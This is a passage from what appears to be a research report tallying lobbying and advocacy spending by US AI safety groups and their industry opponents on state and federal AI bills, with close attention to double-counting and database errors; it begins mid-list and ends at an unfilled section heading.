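- The Alliance for Secure AI launched in 2025 and works mainly through the media and public education.

Each cell in the table gives revenue first, then expenses. "Missing" means there is no usable figure for that year, not that the group spent nothing. Returns for 2026 can't exist until the year is over.

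| Organisation | Legal form | Founded | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) group | 2023 | $718,870 / $139,139 | $3,577,153 / $2,394,762 | Missing |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) group | 2023 | $501,673 / $23,064 | $5,244,469 / $2,592,128 | Missing |
| Center for AI Policy | 501(c)(4) group | 2023 | About $673,200 / $301,500 (year uncertain) | Missing | Missing |
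| Secure AI Project | 501(c)(4) group | Missing; first return covers 2024 | Missing | $195,025 / $0 | Missing |
| Encode | Probably a 501(c)(4) group, at least in part | 2020 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Future of Life Institute, US policy work | 501(c)(3) charity | 2014 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| ControlAI, US work | Missing | 2023 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| PauseAI, US work | Missing | 2023 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
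| The Alliance for Secure AI | Missing | 2025 | Did not exist | Did not exist | Missing |

Summaries in several databases would fill some of these gaps, but they contain serious errors. Impala lists a $16.8 million grant to ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. ARI's entire revenue for 2023 and 2024 was $5.7 million, and Grantable gives $16.8 million as the total of all 29 grants the fund made in 2024. An automated summary almost certainly mistook the fund's total for a single grant. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* says the Action Fund sent Congress 15 proposals for defence and general funding bills, but Green-Lowe claims what look like the same 15 for the Center for AI Policy. Longterm Wiki also dates the Action Fund to 2022, which is when the charity began.

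### How one budget can look like two

A charity and its sister 501(c)(4) group often share a president, an office and some staff, but they are legally separate organisations, each with its own board, accounts and tax return. When an employee works for both, the charity can pay for time spent on research and the 501(c)(4) group for time spent lobbying. If the charity rents the office, the 501(c)(4) group should pay its share of the rent. Otherwise, tax-deductible gifts would subsidise unlimited lobbying.

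The charity can also make a grant to its sister 501(c)(4) group, but it generally has to restrict the grant to purposes a charity could pursue itself or count the money against its own lobbying limit. Suppose the charity gives $1 million, and the 501(c)(4) group spends it on salaries. Both report $1 million of expenses, so adding the two returns gives $2 million, although only $1 million went to anyone outside the two groups.

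ARI's sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, began in 2024. According to Siviq, it had no employees and paid none of its officers. Carson was president of both organisations, and two of ARI's full-time staff, Eric Gastfriend and Adam Pastrich, each worked about an hour a week for the charity. The same person kept the books for both organisations.

The charity's revenue in 2024 was $4,631,047 and its expenses were $954,332, of which $935,000 was a grant to the Aspen Institute, a large educational nonprofit. The charity's stated programme was nonpartisan education about AI for policymakers. It had $500,000 in unpaid bills at the end of the year, nearly all of which must have been part of the Aspen grant, since its other expenses for the year were only $19,332.

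Together, the two organisations reported $9,875,516 of revenue and $3,546,460 of expenses. Neither reported a grant to the other, so the combined expenses don't count any such grant twice. The only visible link between them is $110,283 that ARI lists as a debt to the charity and the charity lists as an asset. It could be ARI's share of a joint bill or a gift that went into the wrong account, and repaying it would be a transfer in either case.

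Adding the two organisations' expenses would have double-counted the $935,000 if the charity had given it to ARI instead of the Aspen Institute and ARI had spent it on staff. ARI's expenses would then have been $3,527,128 and the charity's still $954,332, for a total of $4,481,460. Only $3,546,460 would have left the two organisations, so the total would have been 26% too high. Subtracting any grant that one organisation makes to the other corrects this error.

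Of the correct total of $3,546,460, only ARI's $2,592,128 should be counted as advocacy. The Aspen grant paid for education, and the charity reported no lobbying on its return.

Open Philanthropy listed a grant of $3 million over two years under both ARI and the Center for Responsible Innovation, which could be two separate grants or one listed twice. The two returns slightly favor separate grants. At the end of 2024, donors still owed the charity exactly $1.5 million, which would fit the second half of such a grant if it dates from 2024. But the public returns don't name the donors, so this is weak evidence.

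The Action Fund and the Center for AI Safety are harder to separate. They share a website, and Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center, is also the Action Fund's unpaid president. According to Siviq, the Action Fund received $98,798 in donated services or facilities in 2024, which don't count as expenses on Form 990. The donor's name isn't public, and the Center is an obvious guess but still a guess.

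A search based on the Form 990 question about related organisations would miss both of these pairs, because the Action Fund and the Center for Responsible Innovation each answered no. The Center for Responsible Innovation's answer may well be correct, since the legal test concerns control, such as a shared majority on the board, and Carson seems to be the only voting board member it shares with its counterpart. The Action Fund's answer is more puzzling, because it also reported that its accounts were part of a consolidated audit, which normally covers organisations under common control.

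Counting the charity's budget as advocacy spending would inflate the total much more for this second pair than for the first. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the charity's budget as $7.2 million and its revenue as $10.2 million, again for the "2024 filing year". Adding the Action Fund's expenses brings the total under the Center for AI Safety name to about $9.6 million, but three-quarters of that is the budget of the charity, which mostly supports research and trains researchers.

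### The dispute over research and advocacy

In 2025, Green-Lowe announced that the Center for AI Policy would close within 30 days unless it found new funding. The announcement began a series of posts in which Green-Lowe argued that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research.

His argument starts with Congress because a new president can cancel an executive order and Congress can override a state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws. Its members want to pass bills that are popular as well as sound, so he thinks a good policy paper achieves little unless someone takes it to the people who write bills and can show that voters care. He wrote that many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

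Green-Lowe's best example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The aim was to stop terrorists from designing a weapon with AI and ordering the parts by post. Plenty of people in the field study this danger, but according to Green-Lowe, his centre was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill, even though it was fairly uncontroversial.

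He also reported that in just under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, his centre held 406 meetings with congressional offices, ran 20 events, made 46 press appearances and produced 14 research papers. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. Outsiders can't check the claim about the edits because he followed Washington's norms of confidentiality and didn't name the offices. The meetings are evidence that the centre worked hard, but not that another $1 million for advocacy would have done more than another $1 million for research.

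One critic objected to his comparison of 299 corporate lobbyists with the small number of AI safety advocates, arguing that the two groups are not equivalent. An outside lobbyist usually has many clients and may not be committed to any of them, while an advocate at a safety group works on one cause full time. Lobbying firms also often register everyone who helps on a project, even people whose work falls below the legal threshold. And in 2024, several lobbyists at one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so they would have to be counted on both sides.

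Green-Lowe accepted that headcount was a poor measure of influence. He argued only that with 299 people watching, a bill had almost no chance of moving forward without any of them noticing. He thought total spending on staff, lobbyists, advertising, public relations and donations would be a better comparison. He didn't have those totals for the technology companies, but was confident that they far exceeded what the safety groups spent.

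The tax returns support the critic's point that headcount is a poor measure of a group's size. In 2024, the Action Fund had half as many employees as ARI but spent almost as much because it hired outside firms. Counting only its employees would understate its size relative to ARI, while including everyone at those firms would greatly overstate it.

How the safety groups' lobbying spending compares with that of AI companies depends on which companies are included. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* puts OpenAI's lobbying at $380,000 in 2023 and $1,130,000 in 2024. ARI and the Action Fund together paid outside lobbyists $968,737 in 2024, not far below OpenAI's total. But Microsoft spent about $19.5 million on lobbying over the same two years, and the Center acknowledged that it couldn't say how much of this concerned AI. If even a tenth did, Microsoft alone would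 have matched what the two safety groups paid outside lobbyists in 2024.

The broader claim, that funders neglected advocacy, is only partly convincing. ARI and the Action Fund raised $8.8 million in 2024, more than seven times their 2023 total. Some donors were willing to pay for advocacy, and their refusal to fund one organisation might reflect their view of that organisation. Green-Lowe anticipated this objection and asked readers to consider the general case even if they didn't want to support his centre. A proper test of the claim would require a total for governance research funding in the same years, sorted by what the money paid for rather than by how recipients describe themselves.

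The Center for AI Policy shut down later in 2025.

### What the documented budgets add up to

ARI, the Action Fund and the Secure AI Project had documented expenses of $4,986,890 in 2024. ARI accounted for $2,592,128 and the Action Fund for $2,394,762, with none documented for the Secure AI Project. The three groups reported revenue of $9,016,647, including $3.1 million promised to ARI but not yet paid. Adding the Center for Responsible Innovation would bring total expenses to $5,941,222.

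The true total for 2024 was certainly higher, because the Center for AI Policy also operated all year. If its six employees cost as much on average as staff at ARI or the Action Fund, they would have added between $0.9 million and $1 million. This is a rough guess, since the center may have paid less, and it excludes rent, events and outside firms.

The documented budgets are not enough to calculate a total for 2025. The Action Fund signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, and the Secure AI Project filed its 2024 return three days earlier. If they take as long this time, their 2025 returns will appear after the midterms. Longterm Wiki gives a figure of $420,000 for the Action Fund's lobbying in 2025, but lobbying is only part of the group's budget.

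According to their 2024 returns, ARI, the Action Fund and the Secure AI Project began 2025 with combined net assets of $5.1 million, including the money promised to ARI. That was enough to repeat their 2024 spending without new gifts, provided the promised money arrived in time.

Usable 2024 budget figures are missing for five groups that were active that year: the Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. For 2025, usable figures are missing for all nine groups, including the newly launched Alliance for Secure AI.

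## How much was spent lobbying on state AI bills?

Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 lobbying on an AI bill in Nebraska in early 2026, the clearest registered figure for AI safety groups' lobbying on a state AI bill. Figures for the safety groups' spending are missing for the larger fights over California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Figures are available for some of their opponents, but each is a total for every bill the opponent lobbied on.

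The missing payments should be in the state registers, so a patient researcher could fill these gaps.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, assess risks, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, or face large fines, according to *California's Approach to AI Governance*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing platform for researchers.

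The three sponsors of California's SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. The Future of Life Institute also backed it. Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

The opposition was much larger, at least by number of names, with more than 150 organisations and people against the bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Google, OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all spoke against it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) that the bill would have required developers to guarantee that their models would never cause certain harms. Meta warned lawmakers that the bill would endanger the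 open-source models that startups rely on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body.

The number of opponents is a poor measure of spending, because a startup that signs a letter at its investor's request counts the same as Google. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies.

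The bill was pending from 7 February to 29 September 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, so the lobbying falls in the reports for the first three quarters of that year. Payments by all three sponsors are missing for all three quarters.

Such figures are hard to find partly because California publishes its lobbying data as part of a single file of more than 4 gigabytes. *Lobbyist employers from Cal-Access*, a free tool by a programmer known as jeremiak, extracts how much each employer of lobbyists spent per quarter and which bills it lobbied on. Running it on the 2023–2024 session should give the sponsors' totals.

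Until someone does that, the Action Fund's tax return gives an upper limit for part of the answer. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024, for all places and subjects, so it paid lobbying firms in Sacramento no more than that and may have paid them far less. Longterm Wiki lists $490,000 of lobbying by the Action Fund that year, which is probably its federal total, since federal reports round to the nearest $10,000. The $11,237 difference isn't a reliable estimate for California, because federal totals can include the pay of a group's own staff.

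Companies, unions and advocacy groups spent a record $545 million lobbying California's government in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). Even the full $501,237 would be less than 0.1% of that total.

### Dividing a payment among several bills

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. That was the most Google had ever spent there in a quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But Google was also lobbying against AB 886, a bill that would have forced technology platforms to pay news outlets, and the register doesn't show how much it spent on each bill.

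California's Government Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires lobbyist employers to describe their "specific lobbying interests" but not to report a sum for each. In September 2026 the state's Fair Political Practices Commission proposed amending its reporting rule. The draft, *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* (2026), still sorts payments by type, such as fees to lobbying firms.

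Anyone who wants a figure for SB 1047 alone has to choose a rule for dividing the total, and Google's quarter shows how much the choice matters. Suppose Google listed 17 bills, including SB 1047. (It registered to lobby on 17 bills in 2025, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025).)

- **The whole quarter.** SB 1047 gets all $10.7 million.
- **An equal share per bill.** SB 1047 gets one-seventeenth, or about $629,000.
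- **A share by stated priority.** The bill that the company fought hardest comes first, and the others divide what remains. Google's total was nearly 90 times what it had been a year earlier, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. If AB 886 accounted for the whole increase, about $120,000 remains for the other 16 bills, or $7,500 each.

The first answer is more than 1,400 times the last. The third rule is the most believable here, but its $7,500 is probably too low, since Google publicly opposed SB 1047 and may have given it more attention than most bills. Even if SB 1047 accounted for all of the remaining $120,000, the equal-share rule would overstate Google's spending on it about fivefold.

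The best way to count spending depends on the sponsor. Counting the whole quarter is reasonable for a group that came to Sacramento mainly for one bill, as the Action Fund probably did. It would badly overstate what Economic Security California Action spent on the bill. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action*, an entry in a database of positions on legislation, links that group and its affiliates to bills on surveillance pricing, unemployment insurance and health coverage. For this group, an equal share is a better starting point, with the whole quarter as an upper limit. Encode probably falls between the two.

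Counting the bills can also be difficult. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a financial trade group, named SB 1047 as one of seven bills in its report for the same quarter, which appears in the California Target Book, a political reference service. The report also lists regulations under two older laws, and it repeats several bills because the association also lobbied the governor's office or a state agency about them. If the association's lobbying spending is divided equally, SB 1047's share is one-seventh counting only the bills, one-ninth counting the regulations too, and one-fourteenth counting every mention. The association didn't list SB 1047 among the matters it raised with the governor's office, which suggests that the bill wasn't a high priority.

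Some reports list a bill after it has died. California Target Book pages show that Amazon named SB 1047 in its report for October to December 2024, and that TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that favours technology regulation, named it in a coalition report filed for January to March 2025. The filers may have copied old lists. California also reuses bill numbers in later sessions, and the reports don't specify the session, so a search for "SB 1047" can turn up spending on a different bill.

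An opponent's money may also appear under another organisation's name. The Markup found that in 2025 Google publicly stated its position on only one of its 17 bills, while it paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators on its behalf.

### SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025) explains that the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster.

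Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored this bill, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Action Fund as the third sponsor. Labour unions, civil society organisations, other AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

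The California Senate passed an early version of the bill 37–0 in May 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Figures for the three sponsors' 2025 payments are missing. The Chamber of Progress spent nearly $200,000 lobbying the California legislature in the first half of that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. That total covers every bill it lobbied on, including two on companion chatbots, so it spent less than that on SB 53 in those months. The total also excludes July to September, when the legislature passed SB 53 and Newsom signed it. Tech Policy Press expected lobbying to have peaked in that quarter.

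The article gives first-half totals for three more industry groups: nearly $200,000 for TechNet, $60,000 for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and $40,000 for the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. All three lobbied on the chatbot bills. Without evidence that they lobbied against SB 53, their totals can't be added to the cost of opposing it.

A list of bills also doesn't show what an organisation wanted, so a company that lobbied to kill a bill can have the same entry as one that lobbied to soften it. Anthropic, for instance, gave SB 1047 qualified support only after Wiener had amended it in response to industry comments. Any lobbying payments Anthropic made before then may have gone partly towards narrowing the bill.

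### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required the largest AI developers to adopt a safety protocol, review it every year, and withhold any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

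New York's governor can ask for amendments after the legislature has passed a bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described this stage in October 2025, when supporters worried less about a veto than about a weaker law. Lobbying therefore continued for six months after the June vote, until Governor Hochul signed the weakened version in December. A spending total that stopped in June would leave out this later lobbying.

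The Future of Life Institute was among the AI safety groups that campaigned for the bill. Labour groups and the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, also supported it. This section does not include the payments that these supporters registered in New York. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

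Among the opponents, the American Innovators Network has the best-documented spending. Transformer found state records of contracts worth more than $250,000 between the network and lobbying firms for work in Albany and across New York in 2025. This is the amount agreed to, not necessarily the amount spent, and it covers all the network's lobbying in the state. Still, the network seems to have made New York a higher priority than California, where it spent $40,000 in the first half of 2025.

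Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice, another technology trade group, also lobbied against the bill. The Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto it. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

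*RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter asking readers to support the RAISE Act, claimed without giving a source that the industry was "likely spending millions" to get the bill vetoed. The claim is plausible, since Alphabet, Meta and several trade groups were all lobbying, but the American Innovators Network's contracts account for only a small part of that amount. The industry's largest documented expense connected with the bill came later, when Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores in his congressional primary.

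### The 2026 bills

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's own AI safety law, SB 315. Encode says on its website that it helped pass the bill, which it calls the nation's strongest. That help could have been anything from hiring a lobbying firm to sending someone to testify, so the claim doesn't show whether Encode spent money on lobbying. This report has no figures for what Encode and others, including the bill's opponents, spent on lobbying in Illinois.

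Lobbying in Republican-led states is better documented because the Washington Examiner searched public records. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same Nebraska law firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January 2026. On 15 January, a Republican legislator introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. It would require companies that operate AI chatbots to submit safety plans, set up a formal system for reducing risks, and publish these materials.

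By mid-March the two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska, not counting their own staff's time. The Washington Examiner calls this a considerable sum for one state, and a comparison with California supports that. Together they spent about $20,000 a month, while the Chamber of Progress spent about $33,000 a month in California, which has roughly 20 times as many people. The timing suggests that they hired the firm mainly because of the Nebraska bill, and if so, it is reasonable to count the whole amount as spending on that bill.

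Encode and the Secure AI Project also registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before Republicans there introduced similar bills. This report has no figures for what they paid those lobbyists. Encode's $10,000 donation to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, who introduced the Utah bill, counts as election spending.

Critics of the bills argued that rigid safety plans would slow innovation and that differing state laws would create uncertainty for businesses. The Trump administration tried to discourage AI regulation in all three states. Officials acting for a government generally don't register as lobbyists, so a state register could show little opposition to a bill that the White House was working to stop.

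In the table, "missing" again means that there is no usable figure.

| Bill | AI safety groups' registered lobbying | Opponents' registered lobbying | What the known figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Missing for all three sponsors | Google: $10.7 million | July to September 2024; all bills, including AB 886 |
| SB 53, California | Missing for all three sponsors | Chamber of Progress: nearly $200,000 | January to June 2025; all bills |
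| RAISE Act, New York | Missing | American Innovators Network: more than $250,000 | Contracts for 2025; all New York lobbying |
| SB 315, Illinois | Missing | Missing | None |
| Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, Nebraska | Encode and Secure AI Project: nearly $50,000 | Missing | January to mid-March 2026; no staff time |
| Utah and Tennessee bills | Missing | Missing | None |

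### Work outside the registers

Registered lobbying is only part of the cost of campaigning for a bill. Employees who aren't lobbyists do much of the work of drafting the text, studying the risks, answering legislators' questions and recruiting allies. In 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation spent nearly three times as much on its whole advocacy and lobbying programme as it paid outside lobbyists. A rough estimate using the same ratio puts the cost of the Nebraska campaign at about $145,000. That may be too high, because Americans for Responsible Innovation has a large staff in Washington, while Encode and the Secure AI Project relied on a local firm in Nebraska.

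Polls are another easily missed cost. On 18 September 2024, 11 days before the veto of SB 1047, Economic Security California Action publicised a YouGov poll showing 80% support for the bill, according to the list of announcements in its *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll on the bill it supported and cited the results in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives. The Washington Examiner doesn't give the cost of the poll or the messages.

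Volunteer work may cost almost nothing and still affect a governor's decision. On 12 December 2025, more than 150 New York parents sent Governor Hochul a letter supporting the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organised the letter with ParentsTogether. The Future of Life Institute asked New Yorkers among its more than 44,000 newsletter subscribers to fill in a form telling the governor they supported the bill. The main expense in both cases was probably a few days of staff time.

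Lobbying registers cover some spending on public campaigning, but not all of it. Under the FPPC's *Accounting by Lobbyist Employers*, lobbyist employers in California must record payments for urging other people to contact officials directly. The cost of an advertisement that asked readers to call Newsom about SB 1047 should therefore appear in its sponsor's total, while the cost of one that only praised the bill might not.

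New York's records also include some of this work. An American Innovators Network contract with the firm J Strategies covered "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach. Transformer separately found, using online platforms' advertising records, that the network had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements about the RAISE Act and other New York bills. If the network bought any of those advertisements through its lobbying firms, adding the two figures would count that money twice.

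## How much was spent lobbying Congress?

The available records show about $806,000 of federal lobbying by AI safety groups in 2025. They cover only part of the year for most of the groups and none of it for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), probably the largest spender, so the true figure may be about twice as high. Anthropic spent $3.1 million that year, though only some of it went toward lobbying on safety rules. These figures include lobbying of federal agencies and the White House, which federal lobbying reports don't separate from lobbying of Congress.

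### The fights over preemption

House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into H.R. 1, the tax-and-spending bill also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. OpenAI and Google supported the moratorium because they thought differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that the country couldn't wait for Congress to regulate AI. Some Senate Republicans objected too, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

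Supporters of preemption tried again later that year with the annual defence bill, but failed. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports. That year, 38 states enacted AI laws.

Lasting preemption of state AI laws still needs an act of Congress, because a later president could withdraw President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 against those laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was already working on a bill when Trump signed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). The White House published its own framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress to enact it.

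In August 2026, Legis1 described federal AI legislation as stalled. The midterms may be part of the reason. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) that election years reduce the appetite for sweeping bills that could give the other party a victory.

The same Legis1 article mentions a "$150 million AI lobbying war" over preemption. That figure probably includes money that the AI super PACs raised for elections. It can't come from federal lobbying reports, which don't give amounts by issue.

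### What the safety groups reported

The table gives federal lobbying expenses. Reports for July to September 2026 are due on 20 October, so the last column stops in June.

| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Missing | $490,000, possibly too high | $310,000 | Missing | Secondary |
| Center for AI Policy | Included under 2024 | About $330,000 to $410,000, including late 2023 | $151,756 (January–June) | Closed | Secondary; 2024 is an estimate |
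| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not yet registered | $230,000 (July–September only) | Missing | Missing | Official report |
| Encode | Not yet registered | Not yet registered | $50,000 (April–June only) | Missing | Official report |
| Future of Life Institute | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Secondary; about $450,000 in all to March 2026 |
| AI Policy Network | Not yet lobbying | Not yet lobbying | $264,000 (January–September) | Missing | Secondary |
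| American Security Fund | Missing | Missing | $30,000 (July–September only) | Missing | Official report |
| The Alliance for Secure AI Action | Did not exist | Did not exist | Missing | Missing | Official report without a usable amount |

Encode's lobbying report for April to June 2025 gives the closest available figure for spending against the moratorium. The Senate voted on 1 July, so nearly all the lobbying on the provision fell in that quarter. Encode AI (2025) reported spending $50,000 and listed two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen. They lobbied on preemption in H.R. 1, on the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual exploitation imagery online, and on the defence bill, where Encode wanted procurement rules to address weapons of mass destruction.

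Dividing the $50,000 equally among those three subjects gives about $16,700 for H.R. 1. That may be too low, since the moratorium threatened the state laws that Encode had spent years campaigning for, and its lobbyists could easily have spent most of June on it. Even the whole $50,000 is small for a national fight. Encode's accounting method excludes state lobbying and appeals to the public, so the $50,000 would not include any money it spent getting voters to call their senators.

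Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying from July to September 2024. It lobbied on the "responsible governance" of AI and the AI parts of the annual funding bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and science agencies. One of its two lobbyists, Doug Calidas, had been Senator Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff. At that rate, the group would have spent $920,000 a year. That is between the $467,500 it paid outside lobbyists in 2024 and the $1.36 million cost of its whole advocacy programme, so the quarter looks fairly typical.

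If ARI kept spending at the same rate in 2025, the groups' total for that year rises from about $806,000 to about $1.7 million. That total is still incomplete because it includes no figure for the Future of Life Institute or the Alliance and only one quarter for Encode.

The Future of Life Institute lobbies through the law firm Dentons. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* reports a total of about $450,000 through March 2026 but gives no starting date, so the spending can't be divided by year, and some of it may date from before 2023.

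The table includes two groups not mentioned earlier. The AI Policy Network began federal lobbying in 2025. According to Legis1, its staff lobby on preparing for AI as capable as people, stopping the spread of the most advanced models, and making developers liable for harm. The American Security Fund describes itself in the U.S. Senate lobbying database as a nonprofit advocating for AI safety and biosecurity. If these descriptions are accurate, both groups belong in the core class.

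The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025 and names seven pieces of legislation. They include the defence bill, a bill on AI's effects on jobs, and two bills on exports of advanced chips, the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. Supporters of preemption had tried to attach it to the defence bill, but the report doesn't show which of that bill's provisions the group lobbied on.

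Two other organisations are too uncertain for the table:

- The Open Philanthropy Action Fund appears in two reports for April to June 2026, each showing $110,000 and the same lobbying firm, Kyle House Group. Legis1 treats them as separate reports, but the amount, firm and four lobbyists all match, so one may be a correction or a duplicate. Neither names an issue. The fund pays for work on many causes, and none of this money counts as AI lobbying without better evidence.
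- Guardrails Action hired the firm Port Side Strategies in August 2026 to lobby on consumer safety, labour and telecommunications. Its name suggests a link to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance. The firm's first quarterly report on this work is due on 20 October.

### How $310,000 becomes $420,000

Longterm Wiki puts the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's 2025 lobbying spending at $420,000, the sum of $310,000 that the fund reported as its own lobbying expenses and $110,000 that an outside firm reported receiving from the fund.

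The sum almost certainly double-counts the $110,000 that the Action Fund paid an outside firm. An organisation that files its own lobbying report must include what it pays outside firms, and the firm reports the same payment as income in a separate filing. If the Action Fund followed this rule, it spent $310,000 on lobbying, of which $110,000 went to the firm and about $200,000 to its own staff and other costs. Adding the firm's income to that figure makes the total 35% too high.

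For now, $310,000 is the better figure. The $420,000 could be right only if the Action Fund had mistakenly left the firm's fees out of its own reports. The annual figures give no sign of this, since the Action Fund's $310,000 is more than the firm's $110,000. But both figures come from Longterm Wiki, and comparing the original reports by quarter could still reveal an omission. For example, the Action Fund must have left something out if it reported $20,000 for a quarter in which the firm reported receiving $40,000 from it.

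Longterm Wiki may have calculated its $490,000 figure for 2024 the same way. If so, the Action Fund's true total for that year would also be lower.

Legis1 makes the same addition for the AI Policy Network, combining $264,000 of in-house lobbying with $85,000 paid to the firm Skyline Capitol for a total of $349,000 in the first nine months of 2025. The table uses $264,000 because the network's own reports should already include the $85,000.

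ARI's figures may have this problem as well. Legis1 gives a total of $2.81 million since April 2024 and lists fees to three outside firms. If the total runs to March 2026, it averages about $350,000 a quarter. ARI itself reported $230,000 for one quarter of 2024, and its tax return shows that it paid outside firms an average of about $117,000 a quarter that year. Those amounts add up to $347,000, which is close enough to Legis1's average to suggest that Legis1 added them too. But ARI's spending may instead have grown, and its reports for 2025 would show which explanation is right.

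When a client doesn't file its own lobbying report, the outside firm's report is the one to use. The Future of Life Institute seems not to file its own, so a compiler who discarded every outside firm's report would record its lobbying spending as zero.

### Checking the Center for AI Policy's total

Legis1 puts the Center for AI Policy's federal lobbying at $483,720 across nine filings since December 2023. Its article covers the first quarter of 2025, when the center spent $77,591. It also attributes eight filings worth $531,720 to Katherine Forscey, one of the center's lobbyists. If those eight are among the center's nine, the two totals are inconsistent, because eight of the filings can't be worth more than all nine.

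A second Legis1 article, covering the following quarter, puts the centre's own total since 2024 at $531,720, also across eight filings. The two totals differ by exactly $48,000, possibly because one includes a single report that the other omits.

The number of filings is also too high. From late 2023 to March 2025, the centre would have owed six quarterly reports. The other three might include its registration, which lists no amount, and corrected versions of earlier reports. A corrected report normally repeats the quarter's full amount, so adding it to the original counts that quarter twice.

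The $483,720 may already include the $74,165 that the centre spent from April to June 2025. If it stops in March, the total to the end of June is $557,885. The centre therefore probably spent between $480,000 and $560,000 on lobbying up to mid-2025, or less if either total counts a corrected report twice. Subtracting the $151,756 for the first half of 2025 leaves the table's estimate of about $330,000 to $410,000 for late 2023 and 2024.

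Legis1's figures for individual lobbyists can't narrow this range, because Legis1 credits each lobbyist with the full value of every report that names them. The figures for the centre's three lobbyists add up to $1.37 million, nearly three times the same article's figure for the organisation.

Legis1 also says that the centre used only its own staff to lobby. But ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists four other people as lobbyists, including Mark Williams, a former chief of staff to two members of Congress. If this is the same organisation, it hired an outside firm at some point. The centre's own reports should already include the firm's fees, so the total would not change.

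### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

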